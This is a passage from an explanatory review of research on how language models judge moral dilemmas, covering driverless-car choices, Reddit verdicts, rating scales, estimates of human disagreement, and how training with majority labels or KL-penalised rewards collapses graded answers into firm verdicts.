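Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 scenarios. They classed each scenario by whether people mostly broke the rule, mostly kept it or split (between 40% and 60%), then classed the models' answers the same way. The paper lists one well-matched model from each of six developers. These models put 35% to 65% of the scenarios in the same class as people did, compared with a third for random guessing.

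A model that gives firm verdicts can still respond to reasons on the other side. Sauter and Schirmer rewrote the scenarios to strengthen the case for breaking the rule, for example by turning anonymous hostages into the decision-maker's family. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it, and the models that had kept the rule most firmly moved about as much as the others. People moved most when the scenario involved someone close to them, while the models moved most, on average, when it spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule.

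### Driverless cars and the order of the options

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people which of two groups a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) turned its dilemmas into text and tested each of four models on up to 50,000 of them. For each attribute, such as youth, he calculated how much more often a model spared a group with that attribute than a group without it.

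Most of the models shared the main human preferences for saving people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, and often showed them more strongly. People slightly favour pedestrians over passengers and women over men, while three of the four models clearly favoured both pedestrians and women. GPT-4's preferences for saving humans, larger groups and those who obeyed the law were also stronger than people's. Takemoto suggests that models may lean towards more uncompromising decisions.

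Part of this gap could arise from comparing one model with a crowd. Suppose 60% of people would always spare the younger group and 40% would always spare the older one. The difference between the two rates is 0.2 for the crowd as a whole, but 1 or −1 for each person. A model with a difference of 0.6 would therefore be more extreme than the crowd but less extreme than any person in it.

More seriously, Oh and Demberg found that the options in Takemoto's scenarios were unbalanced. When the groups differed in size, Case 1 favoured the larger group about three quarters of the time. It also usually favoured old people over young ones and pets over humans. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to have all three preferences.

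They generated balanced scenarios and tested seven models again. One version of OLMo, a small open model, answered "Case 2" 99% of the time. The larger models still had preferences on several attributes, though many of these differed from those Takemoto had reported. Even GPT-4 chose Case 2 almost twice as often as Case 1, although a model that responded only to the content would have chosen them about equally.

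Oh and Demberg then compared four open models' answers to the same dilemma under 16 forms of the prompt. Mistral 7B changed its answer about 10% of the time when only the labels were swapped and 78% of the time when the two outcomes were swapped, as we would expect from a model that picks mostly by position. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was more consistent. When the options kept their "Case 1" and "Case 2" labels, other changes to the prompt altered 16% of its answers on average, but it gave the same answer under all 16 forms in only 13% of dilemmas.

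Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent when choosing between more and fewer deaths, or between humans and pets, where people also have clear preferences. It was less consistent on attributes such as fitness and gender. This fits the idea that the position of the options decides the answer when a model has no strong preference. The smaller Llama 3 8B does not fit this explanation, because it changed about half of its answers even on the choice between humans and pets. We can learn almost nothing about a dilemma from a divided vote by a model like that.

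### How closely verdicts match a divided public

None of these experiments measured how people divide on each of many cases, but Russo and colleagues did, with their 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit. Before giving the dilemmas to models, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each story in neutral terms and kept only the few retellings that no longer resembled posts from the forum. This reduced the chance that a model would remember a post, and it also removed a bias. With the original posts, models matched commenters well when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator, but much less well when over 90% condemned the narrator. After the rewriting, models matched commenters about equally well in both situations.

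Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, at a temperature of 1. The share of verdicts that the behaviour was acceptable differed from the human share by an average of about 0.25 for the three OpenAI models and between 0.29 and 0.34 for the others.

These averages are hard to interpret. The dilemmas fall into five groups of almost equal size by human consensus, from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1.0. If we take the midpoint of each group, a model that always gave the majority verdict would have an average difference of 0.25, and so would one that always split its answers evenly. In the most divided group, however, the first model's difference would be 0.45 and the second's 0.05.

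| | All dilemmas | Consensus of 0.5–0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the majority verdict | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Always an even split | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Perfect match, 32 answers each | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| OpenAI models | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Answers pooled from all the models | 0.22 | about 0.3 |

On the most divided dilemmas, the OpenAI models were much closer to a fully collapsed model than to one that matches people. An average of 0.34 could arise in several ways. For example, a model might give the majority verdict 89% of the time on every one of these dilemmas, or it might always give the same verdict on about two thirds of them and match people on the rest. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often defaulted to a single verdict on these dilemmas, which suggests something like the second.

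The OpenAI models have other faults besides collapse. If they averaged 0.25 overall and 0.34 on the most divided group, they must have averaged about 0.23 on the other four groups. Always giving the majority verdict would score 0.20 on those four. So the models sometimes gave inconsistent verdicts, or the minority's verdict, on dilemmas where most people agreed.

Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model give almost the same verdict every time, increased the difference between models and people by 0.03 to 0.12 for all ten models. The models had therefore been giving the other verdict some probability, and in roughly the right cases.

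Russo and colleagues tried several ways to make the answers more varied. Telling the model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender did not help. Pooling the answers of different models helped slightly. Giving the model a different set of values in each run worked by far the best. They counted how often commenters appealed to values such as honesty or autonomy on each topic, then drew a random profile from these counts for every run and told the model to judge by it.

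With this method, the average difference fell to 0.08, and to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. The 0.05 is surprisingly low, because even if a model's probabilities exactly equalled the human shares, the results from 32 independent answers would differ from those shares by about 0.07. On 300 new dilemmas, the difference fell from 0.24 to 0.11, which is easier to believe.

The success of the profiles suggests that the collapse occurs partly because models weigh the same few values every time, and so usually reach the same answer. When models explained their ordinary verdicts, the ten values they mentioned most made up 82% of all mentions, compared with 35% for people's top ten. Profiles produce a split through differences between the judges, as in the group of ten people with different sharp thresholds, but they do not make the model more uncertain about any one answer.

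### What makes a verdict change

A model that grades cases should also be easier to sway on a borderline case than on a clear one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied this with 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum. Another model wrote up to eleven altered versions of each, nearly 30,000 in all. Some had a trivial edit, such as an added remark about the weather. Others changed who was telling the story, or added a sentence meant to influence the verdict. These are the results for the four models they tested:

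| Model | Average normalized entropy | Same verdict in three runs | Changed after a trivial edit | Changed with the point of view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 96% | 7% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 94% | 7% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.093 | 90% | 8% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 87% | 8% | 27% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always gave the same verdict when the text stayed the same, though they would have varied more at a temperature of 1 than at the 0.4 used. Across all four models, trivial edits seemed to change verdicts no more often than chance variation did. The edits clearly had an effect on GPT-4.1, which changed 7% of its verdicts after an edit but was inconsistent on only 4% of the unedited dilemmas.

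Changes in point of view had the largest effect. Some of that effect may come from the instructions, which the researchers also adapted to each version, rather than from the story. A third-person story may also seem more distant, which could reasonably affect how people judge it too.

One dilemma shows that a small change in wording can change a verdict. A man's girlfriend suffers from severe anxiety after drinking caffeine, and he upsets her by questioning her request for Earl Grey. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with the statement "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him.

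Verdicts that found nobody or everybody at fault changed far more often than verdicts that blamed one person. This is partly because over half of all verdicts blamed someone other than the narrator, so a changed verdict was likely to become one of those. Still, these intermediate verdicts, which best suit a borderline case, were the least stable.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also conclude that verdicts change most on dilemmas where the model was already inconsistent. The correlation between entropy and the rate of change ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across models. They estimate that an alteration changes the verdict 35% to 55% of the time at an entropy of 0.4, and 15% to 25% of the time at 0.05.

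Much of this pattern would appear even if the alterations had no effect. With five possible verdicts, an entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35 between two of them. Two runs of the same unaltered text would then disagree 46% of the time, in the middle of the estimated range. At an entropy of 0.05, two runs would disagree about 3% of the time, so the alterations seem to matter most where the model's verdicts were nearly unanimous. If so, such agreement on one version of a story is poor evidence that the model treats the case as clear-cut.

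These comparisons compare a model with itself, so they can't show that a model wavers where people do. There is better evidence that some dilemmas are hard for models in general, and not only because of each model's quirks. In the same study, reasoning models sometimes stopped to check their conclusion or consider another reading of the story. When one model did this, the others did so on the same dilemma 85% of the time. The models agreed on the verdict in only 25% of the dilemmas with the most checking, compared with 82% of those with the least.

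### Foul smells and expert opinion

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested models on MoralChoice scenarios after adding a short passage irrelevant to the choice, such as a description of a foul smell, a pleasant picnic or getting ready for work. They read the probability of each action directly from the model, so random sampling did not affect the results.

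In the ambiguous scenarios, the passages changed the probability of an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. For three of the four models, the change was smaller in the clear scenarios. We would expect this if a model gives intermediate probabilities to ambiguous cases and probabilities near 0 or 1 to clear ones. With two options, raising the difference between the two logits by 0.5 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but raises 0.95 only to 0.97, about a sixth as much. The larger shifts are therefore modest evidence that these three models represent the ambiguous scenarios as closer calls.

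The fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, shifted more on the clear scenarios, where unpleasant passages lowered its probability of choosing the right action by about 30 points. Emotional content explains only part of such effects, since much of the change came from having extra text in the prompt. Compared with a neutral passage instead of none, unpleasant passages lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any model. Three of the four models were very small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and Shaw and colleagues consistently found smaller effects in the other, GPT-4.1.

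Other people's opinions can shift models' answers further. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. They then repeated each question with a note claiming that experts or most respondents had chosen one of the options. On factual questions, a strongly worded note turned 40% of wrong answers into right ones and 32% of right answers into wrong ones, so models were somewhat more likely to accept a good correction than a bad one. On moral questions, both figures were 37%, a pattern the researchers call "direction-blind".

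That conclusion depends on the benchmark's answers, which the models matched on only 50% of the moral questions before seeing any note. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, the questions it got "right" and "wrong" are two random samples of the same questions. The model should change its answer equally often on both, whether or not it can tell good moral advice from bad. The moral questions came from ETHICS, the collection in which Liga and colleagues found that open models usually scored acceptable acts above unacceptable ones. So the two-option format may have hidden the models' ability to tell such acts apart.

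The experiment is stronger evidence that models give way easily. The share of "right" moral answers they abandoned ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 70B to 68% for GPT-4o-mini. Asking the models to reason first raised the average from 37% to 51%, and telling them not to follow outside opinion lowered it to 16%. Where Kim and Flanigan could measure a model's confidence, the model abandoned 41% of the "right" moral answers to which it had given a probability above 0.9, compared with 19% of the equivalent factual answers. Some of that confidence may have been a preference for the letter A or B, but the result is another sign that a probability near 1 does not mean the model treats a moral case as settled.

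### When a model can decline to choose

Most of these experiments discard answers that are not verdicts. In Takemoto's study, Llama 2 gave no clear choice in 20% of the dilemmas, and he left out the results of a larger version because it almost never chose. Oh and Demberg excluded replies in which a model said it could not choose because both outcomes involved deaths, although they considered this a good response in principle. Such a refusal might indicate a borderline case, or it might reflect a general tendency to avoid discussing killing, which would apply just as much to an easy choice.

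The Reddit labels that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used include one for "more information needed", which is close to "it depends". Models seldom chose it. On the unaltered dilemmas, they withheld a verdict 0.2% of the time when they had to explain themselves first, and 2% of the time when the instructions were in a separate system message. When the researchers gave the models only the story, without instructions, 21% of replies contained no verdict.

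Those replies are not necessarily more graded. Another model sorted them into verdicts, and two people who independently sorted a sample agreed on only 66% of it. The share that blamed the narrator also fell from 38% to 9%, and many replies offered support and practical advice. In an ordinary conversation, a model may avoid a verdict to be tactful with the person who wrote to it, even if it would condemn them without hesitation when told to judge. Checking whether models withhold verdicts mainly on dilemmas that divide people would help show whether the reason is tact or doubt.

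Russo and colleagues combined several of their value profiles into a single explanation meant to reflect the range of reasonable views. A hundred people compared these explanations with ordinary ones. They rated the combined explanations better at reflecting several perspectives, by 4.46 to 4.11 on a seven-point scale, and no less clear. But they preferred the combined explanations overall in only 51.6% of comparisons.

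## What models do when they rate a case or estimate human opinion

A rating scale lets a model answer somewhere between "wrong" and "not wrong". On a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), a model could rate the mother's act −1, while a model that reduced the case to yes or no would rate it close to −4 or 4. Researchers can also ask a model how people would rate the act. A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on the other.

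### A correlation of 0.95

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from five published studies, such as yelling at a server and saving someone from being hit by a car. The prompt included 16 other scenarios as examples. The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. Older models that only judged whether acts were immoral had reached 0.79, and the researchers pointed out that such judgments don't distinguish lying from murder.

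The researchers called the result "just one anecdote" and described some exceptions. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers suspect that models do worse when intuitions compete, as loyalty and sportsmanship do for the coach. Intuitions also compete in the phone case, so a high correlation over mostly one-sided acts may not predict how closely models match people on it.

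Even for one-sided acts, the correlation is weak evidence that models grade by degree. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports new human ratings of 30 of the scenarios, and every average was at least 1.9 points from neutral. We calculate from these averages that if a program answered 4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one, its ratings would correlate with people's at 0.99. The four models in the study scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so on these acts the correlation can't show whether a model grades acts or only sorts them into good and bad. The full set of 464 may contain more acts near the middle, but most of a correlation of 0.95 could still come from separating good acts from bad ones.

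### Ratings near the ends of the scale

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a paper in *Scientific Reports* by the university's Matthew Grizzard and his colleagues. They compared ratings from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the version of GPT-3.5 from the 2023 study, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only 9 different scores and the other 16, while the human ratings had 57 different values.

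The 57 values appear to be averages of many people's ratings, which makes the comparison unfair. One person who rates 60 acts in whole numbers from −4 to 4 can use at most nine scores, but an average rounded to two decimals can take 801 values on the same scale. If 60 averages landed on these values at random, about 58 of them would differ, so finding 57 different averages doesn't show that any individual makes fine distinctions. A fairer comparison would count the different scores each person used. The models' repeated scores do matter for ranking the situations, because they leave many ties.

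Averaging also makes people look more moderate than they are. In one of Schröder and colleagues' scenarios, a babysitter shakes a baby so hard that it suffers brain damage. People's ratings averaged −3.49, with a standard deviation of 1.61, and GPT-4o-mini gave −4 in every run. If people answered in whole numbers, those two figures imply that at least three quarters of them chose −4, so the model agreed with most people even though it missed their average by half a point.

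In a newer study, Dillion and colleagues suggest that recent models may no longer have the kind of bias that Grizzard found. They collected ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 people representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity. GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and the open model Qwen 3 32B showed no significant tendency to rate acts higher or lower than people did. But this test uses the average difference, so it would miss a model that rates good acts too high and bad acts too low, because the errors cancel.

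GPT-4o-mini's ratings were further from neutral than people's average ratings for 29 of Schröder and colleagues' 30 original acts. Its ratings differed from people's averages by a mean of 0.89 points, but the mean signed difference was only −0.15 because positive and negative differences largely cancelled out.

The size of the models' errors is more informative than their direction. In the 2026 study, GPT-5's ratings correlated with people's averages at 0.97, but its typical (root-mean-square) error was about one point, and Qwen's was about 0.75. Both are much larger than the 0.23-point gap between random halves of the human sample.

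### Changing a word

To find out whether models respond to the meaning of a scenario or only to familiar wording, Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in each of their 30 scenarios, and sometimes a single letter. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered set, and gave both sets to four models, ten times each. These are some of the average ratings, before and after the change:

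| Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to *shame* him → to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing a lift door before an elderly *neighbour* → *mosquito* can get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
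| Copying a classmate's *answer sheet* → *notes* | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

People's average ratings moved by a mean of 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's ratings moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25. On the altered scenarios, the models' correlations with people fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

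The changes also moved many acts towards the middle of the scale, which the original set hardly covered. People's average rating was within 1.5 points of neutral for 23 of the 60 scenarios, but GPT-4o-mini's rating never was. This could be evidence of collapse, with the model unable to give a middling rating, or the model may have overlooked the changed word. Its rating of −3.82 for shaving an elder suggests that it overlooked the change, since hardly anyone would put shaving a man near the bottom of the scale. When the model did respond to the change, as with the rats and the notes, its rating moved towards the middle.

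A middling human average doesn't always indicate a borderline case, because some of these acts are neutral and others are absurd. In their 2026 reply, Dillion and colleagues report that raters found the altered scenarios more confusing (2.70 on average) than the originals (1.45) or Dillion and colleagues' own 72 altered scenarios (1.58). Raters' moral ratings of the acts in the more confusing scenarios also varied more.

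The models in the 2026 study missed people's average ratings by 1.08 points more on Schröder and colleagues' altered scenarios than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63 points. When Dillion and colleagues also adjusted for the spread of people's ratings, the gap fell to 0.44 points and was no longer statistically significant.

The reply weakens the original result but does not remove it. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the adjusted gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.21 to 1.08 points, so it might be as large as before. The sentence about rightfully convicted prisoners is also clear. Schröder and colleagues had told both the people and the models that strange behaviours were not errors and should be rated as described.

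Adjusting for spread is also questionable in a study of borderline cases. People's ratings may vary because a sentence is muddled or because they disagree about the act, and the adjustment removes both kinds of variation. In Dillion and colleagues' analysis, the models' error grew by about one point for every extra point in the standard deviation of people's ratings. The researchers accept that this is a real limitation if the spread comes from moral ambiguity.

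The newer study found little sign that models ignore meaning when the sentences are clear. Its 72 altered scenarios varied how much the act helped or harmed someone, how vulnerable that person was and whether the act was intentional. The models' ratings of these scenarios correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95, and the models' errors were not significantly larger than on the original scenarios.

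### Five ways to estimate people's ratings

Dillion and colleagues then compared five methods for getting models to reproduce the full distribution of people's ratings, not only the average. The table gives the total variation distance (TVD) and earth mover's distance (EMD) from people's ratings, for GPT-5 alone and averaged over GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen. Lower figures mean a closer match.

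| Method | Procedure | GPT-5: TVD | GPT-5: EMD | All four: TVD | All four: EMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated sampling | The model rates the act 500 times | 0.54 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Proportions | It estimates the share of people who would choose each score | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 1.32 |
| Mean and spread | It estimates the average and standard deviation, and the researchers draw a bell curve | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
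| Expanded | It also estimates the shape of the curve and any separate peaks | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Hybrid | The researchers average the proportions and the bell curve | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

The total variation distance between GPT-5's repeated ratings and people's ratings was about 0.54, the same as for a single fixed score that 46% of people had chosen. When the researchers instead asked GPT-5 to estimate the proportion of people who gave each rating, the distance fell by half. Memory of published data does not fully explain the improvement, because GPT-5's estimates were also much closer to people's ratings than its repeated ratings were on the 72 new scenarios alone (0.31 against 0.53).

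Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and those were poor. Averaged over the four models, the stated proportions had a larger EMD than repeated sampling. Asking for an average and a standard deviation worked better for the weaker models.

With repeated sampling, the model was asked to rate the act itself, while with the other methods it was given a description of a sample of human participants and asked about their answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking about people, not only from the change in format. A model that consistently rates the mother's act −1 would do badly on this test even though its rating is graded, because its 500 answers would not spread out as people's do.

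A second part of the study largely avoids this problem. It used 36 questions from an international survey on family and gender roles in 32 countries. This time, the prompt for repeated sampling told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, so every method concerned people's answers. The gap was even wider, with a TVD of 0.52 for GPT-4.1's repeated answers and 0.13 for its stated proportions across all countries combined. The survey data came out after the model's training had ended, but the model may have learned results from the four earlier surveys in the series.

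A model told to imitate a random participant has to give different answers in different runs, in the right proportions. Models struggled to do this even with Meister and colleagues' biased coin. Describing a real participant to the model helped somewhat. When the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B the age, sex, education, religion and other details of 500 people in each country, the TVD fell from 0.55 to 0.37. The model did better still when it stated the proportions directly, with a TVD of 0.24. When it imitated individuals, the correlation between its answers and theirs was only 0.28.

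The survey results confirm how much a correlation depends on the choice of questions. GPT-4.1's estimates of the average answer in each country correlated with the real averages at 0.60, far below the 0.97 that GPT-5 reached on the moral scenarios. But the two models' typical errors were similar relative to the width of the scales. Unlike the moral scenarios, the survey questions do not contrast cruelty with kindness, so the real averages are much closer together and an error of the same size lowers the correlation more.

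The accuracy of the estimates also depends on whose opinion the researcher wants. GPT-4.1's typical error was about 0.5 points for the United States and 0.9 for Japan. An error of 0.9 is large, since the five-point scales common in this survey span only four points. A model that accurately predicts how Americans would rate the mother may be wrong about people elsewhere.

### Knowing that people disagree

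A good estimate of people's ratings does not show that a model grades the case itself. Three imaginary models could answer questions about the mother like this:

| | Own rating, in every run | Estimate of people who would call the act wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | −1 | 55% |
| Model B | −4 | 55% |
| Model C | −4 | 95% |

Model B can estimate public opinion as well as model A, but it treats the case as clear. Model C also treats the case as clear, and it cannot estimate how people divide. The poor results from repeated sampling are compatible with all three, because none of them varies its answer. The good results from stated proportions rule out model C as a description of GPT-5 in general, but they can't distinguish A from B. To tell those two apart, researchers need to check whether a model's own ratings move towards the middle of the scale as people's verdicts approach an even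 split.

When giving verdicts, at least some models look more like B or C than A. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes research in which models chose between transplant patients and showed little of the indecision that people show.

GPT-5 is also limited in how well it estimates where people disagree. Its estimates of the standard deviation of people's ratings correlated with the real figures at 0.53, so they account for about 28% of the variation between scenarios. Its answers to a simpler question, how much people would vary on a scale from 1 to 7, correlated at 0.49. GPT-4o-mini and even GPT-3.5 did better than chance, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.32 for the standard deviation.

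A model could achieve part of this without any information about how much people disagree over a particular act. Ratings have less room to spread when their average is near the end of the scale, because most of them must be near that end too. On a scale from −4 to 4, the standard deviation can be at most about 1.9 if the average is −3.5, but as much as 4 if it is 0. In Schröder and colleagues' data, the original acts had averages far from neutral and a typical standard deviation of about 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the altered acts. A model that predicted more spread for every act with an average near the middle would often be right. A stricter test would compare scenarios with the same average rating and check whether the model correctly predicts which ones divide people more.

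Some of the spread also comes from poor wording. Across all the scenarios in the 2026 study, including those by Schröder and colleagues, people's ratings varied more when they found a scenario confusing (a correlation of 0.38). GPT-5 was good at predicting which scenarios would confuse people (a correlation of 0.81). It could therefore predict more disagreement over the kitten and the tree from the odd wording alone, without detecting any moral conflict.

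Finally, a standard deviation does not show what people disagree about. If half of a group rates an act −4 and the other half −1, the standard deviation is 1.5, but everyone thinks the act is immoral. If half rates it −1 and half 2, the standard deviation is the same, but people disagree about whether the act is wrong at all. Only the second case is borderline in the sense that matters for a label. The average standard deviation in Dillion and colleagues' scenarios was about 1.35. An even split between −3 and 3 would give a standard deviation of 3, so few of the scenarios can have divided people sharply between right and wrong. The bell curve's good results also suggest this, since it has one peak and can't represent two opposed camps.

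The scenarios that give the best results for stated distributions are mostly ones on which people lean the same way but differ in how strongly. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can predict two opposed groups, such as one that condemns the mother in the phone case and one that defends her. Testing this would require many more acts on which people disagree in their verdicts, not only in their ratings.

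### Confidence in a rating

A model could also express doubt by giving a rating of −3 with low confidence. In Dillion and colleagues' study, models rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 were all less confident in their own ratings where people's ratings varied more, with correlations of −0.22, −0.32 and −0.44 respectively.

This is the study's best evidence that a model's judgment of a case, as distinct from its knowledge of public opinion, becomes less firm where people disagree. But the order of the questions weakens it. In a single prompt, the model had to rate the act, then predict how confusing the scenario would be, how much people's ratings would vary and what their standard deviation would be, and only then give its confidence. The model may have lowered its confidence to match the wide disagreement it had just predicted. Researchers could rule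 this out by asking about confidence in a separate prompt that does not mention other people.

A model's confidence was a poor guide to how close its rating was to people's average. For GPT-5, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.02. GPT-4o-mini had larger errors when it was more confident (0.20), while GPT-3.5 had smaller ones (−0.21). Dillion and colleagues warn against treating a model's confidence as a calibrated estimate of whether its moral judgment matches people's.

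That advice is sound, but the result is not purely a calibration failure. The researchers asked the models how confident they were in their own ratings, not how close those ratings would be to the average. A person who is certain that eating meat is wrong is not miscalibrated just because most people disagree. The question was more exact in the survey on family and gender roles, where the models reported how confident they were in their estimates of people's average answer. Llama 3.3 70B was somewhat more accurate when it was more confident, with a correlation of −0.22 between confidence and error across questions and countries. GPT-4.1's confidence was still almost unrelated to its error, with a correlation of −0.04.

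GPT-5's stated proportions matched people's ratings of the moral scenarios better when the model was more confident (the correlation between confidence and TVD was −0.39). This may be because GPT-5 was more confident when people agreed, and ratings that bunch together could be easier to predict. GPT-3.5's match was worse when it was more confident (0.28), and GPT-4o-mini showed no relationship, so a developer who wants to use a model's confidence to flag disputed cases would have to test whether this works for that model.

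## How training and answer format turn a grade into a verdict

Several models can estimate how people divide over a case and still give the same verdict on it nearly every time. The main suspected causes are the labels a model learns from, the rewards it receives in post-training, and the way people ask for its answer. Researchers can prove mathematically what each would do under ideal conditions, and they have measured much of the effect in open models. How much each contributes to a commercial chatbot's verdicts is still conjecture, because companies rarely release the intermediate versions of their models needed to test this.

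### Majority labels and individual labels

Suppose 60% of people call the mother's act wrong, and a developer trains a model to label acts like hers. The usual measure of error is *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label in the training data. If *q* is the model's probability for "wrong" and the developer includes every person's answer, the average loss is:

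L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

−0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q) = 0, which gives q = 0.6

A proportional label, which records "60% wrong" as a single entry, gives the same formula and the same optimum. If the developer keeps only the majority's answer, the loss is −ln *q*, which keeps falling until *q* reaches 1.

| Model's probability for "wrong" | Loss with individual or proportional labels | Loss with the majority label |
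| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

The proof assumes that the model can fit each case separately, but a real network treats similar cases partly alike. If it could not tell ten cases apart, and most people said "wrong" in seven of them, training on majority labels would push its probability for all ten towards 0.7. That number would reflect how well the network can predict the majority rather than how closely people divide, although it looks like a grade. The model would still be calibrated to the majority labels, since the majority would say "wrong" in 70% of the cases it scored 0.7.

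Pre-training is more like learning from individual labels. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that if many people have answered a question in the training text, cross-entropy loss pushes the model towards giving each answer as often as those people did. But the people who write about a question online may not be typical of everyone.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved that a model's confidence is calibrated exactly when no rule for adjusting it, based only on its current level, would lower the loss. For example, if a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, lowering its confidence on those questions would lower the loss. The researchers conjecture that pre-training finds most of these easy improvements.

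Their measurements fit this. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many post-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the pre-trained version and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which was also trained with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. But these questions had correct answers, and a model could be calibrated on trivia without matching how people divide over the mother's case.

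### How a reward amplifies a small preference

When developers train a model with rewards, they usually add a penalty for departing from the model they started with. The aim is to maximize:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

*KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and *β* (beta) sets the size of the penalty. Suppose there are two answers, with rewards *r₁* for "wrong" and *r₂* for "not wrong". If the starting model says "wrong" with probability *p* and the new one with probability *q*, the quantity to maximize is:

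J(q) = q r₁ + (1 − q) r₂ − β [ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ]

Setting the slope to zero gives:

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

The same rule holds for any number of answers. Each answer's new probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), divided by the sum of these products so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model answers "wrong" 60% of the time and "not wrong" 40% of the time, the reward for "wrong" is 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of "wrong" by e⁵, or about 148, which raises them from 1.5 to 1 to about 223 to 1. The trained model outputs "wrong" 99.6% of the time. The table gives the share of "wrong" answers for other rewards and penalties.

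| Extra reward for "wrong" | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 61% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 99.6% |
| −0.5 | 48% | 1% |

The rewards often come from a *reward model*, a second network that learns to predict which answers human raters prefer. The collapse would occur even if this network matched the raters' disagreement exactly. Under the standard formula, a 60 to 40 preference becomes a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the trained model would answer "wrong" 98.9% of the time.

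This loss of variety is usually called *mode collapse*. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the training algorithm is working correctly when this happens, because the objective itself often has a narrow optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, since every answer keeps some probability. Both are right about the mathematics, but if the minority answer has a probability of 0.4%, a user would see it about once in 220 runs, which we count as collapse.

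Some developers leave out the penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety then keeps declining during training, and that using the penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the decline to the goal of maximizing average reward, which favours the answer with the highest reward even with careful tuning.

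The derivation describes where training would end if it reached the optimum and could set every probability freely. Real training stops earlier, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. It also predicts that two answers with the same reward keep their original probability ratio however small β is, as GX-Chen and colleagues note.

### Measurements before and after post-training

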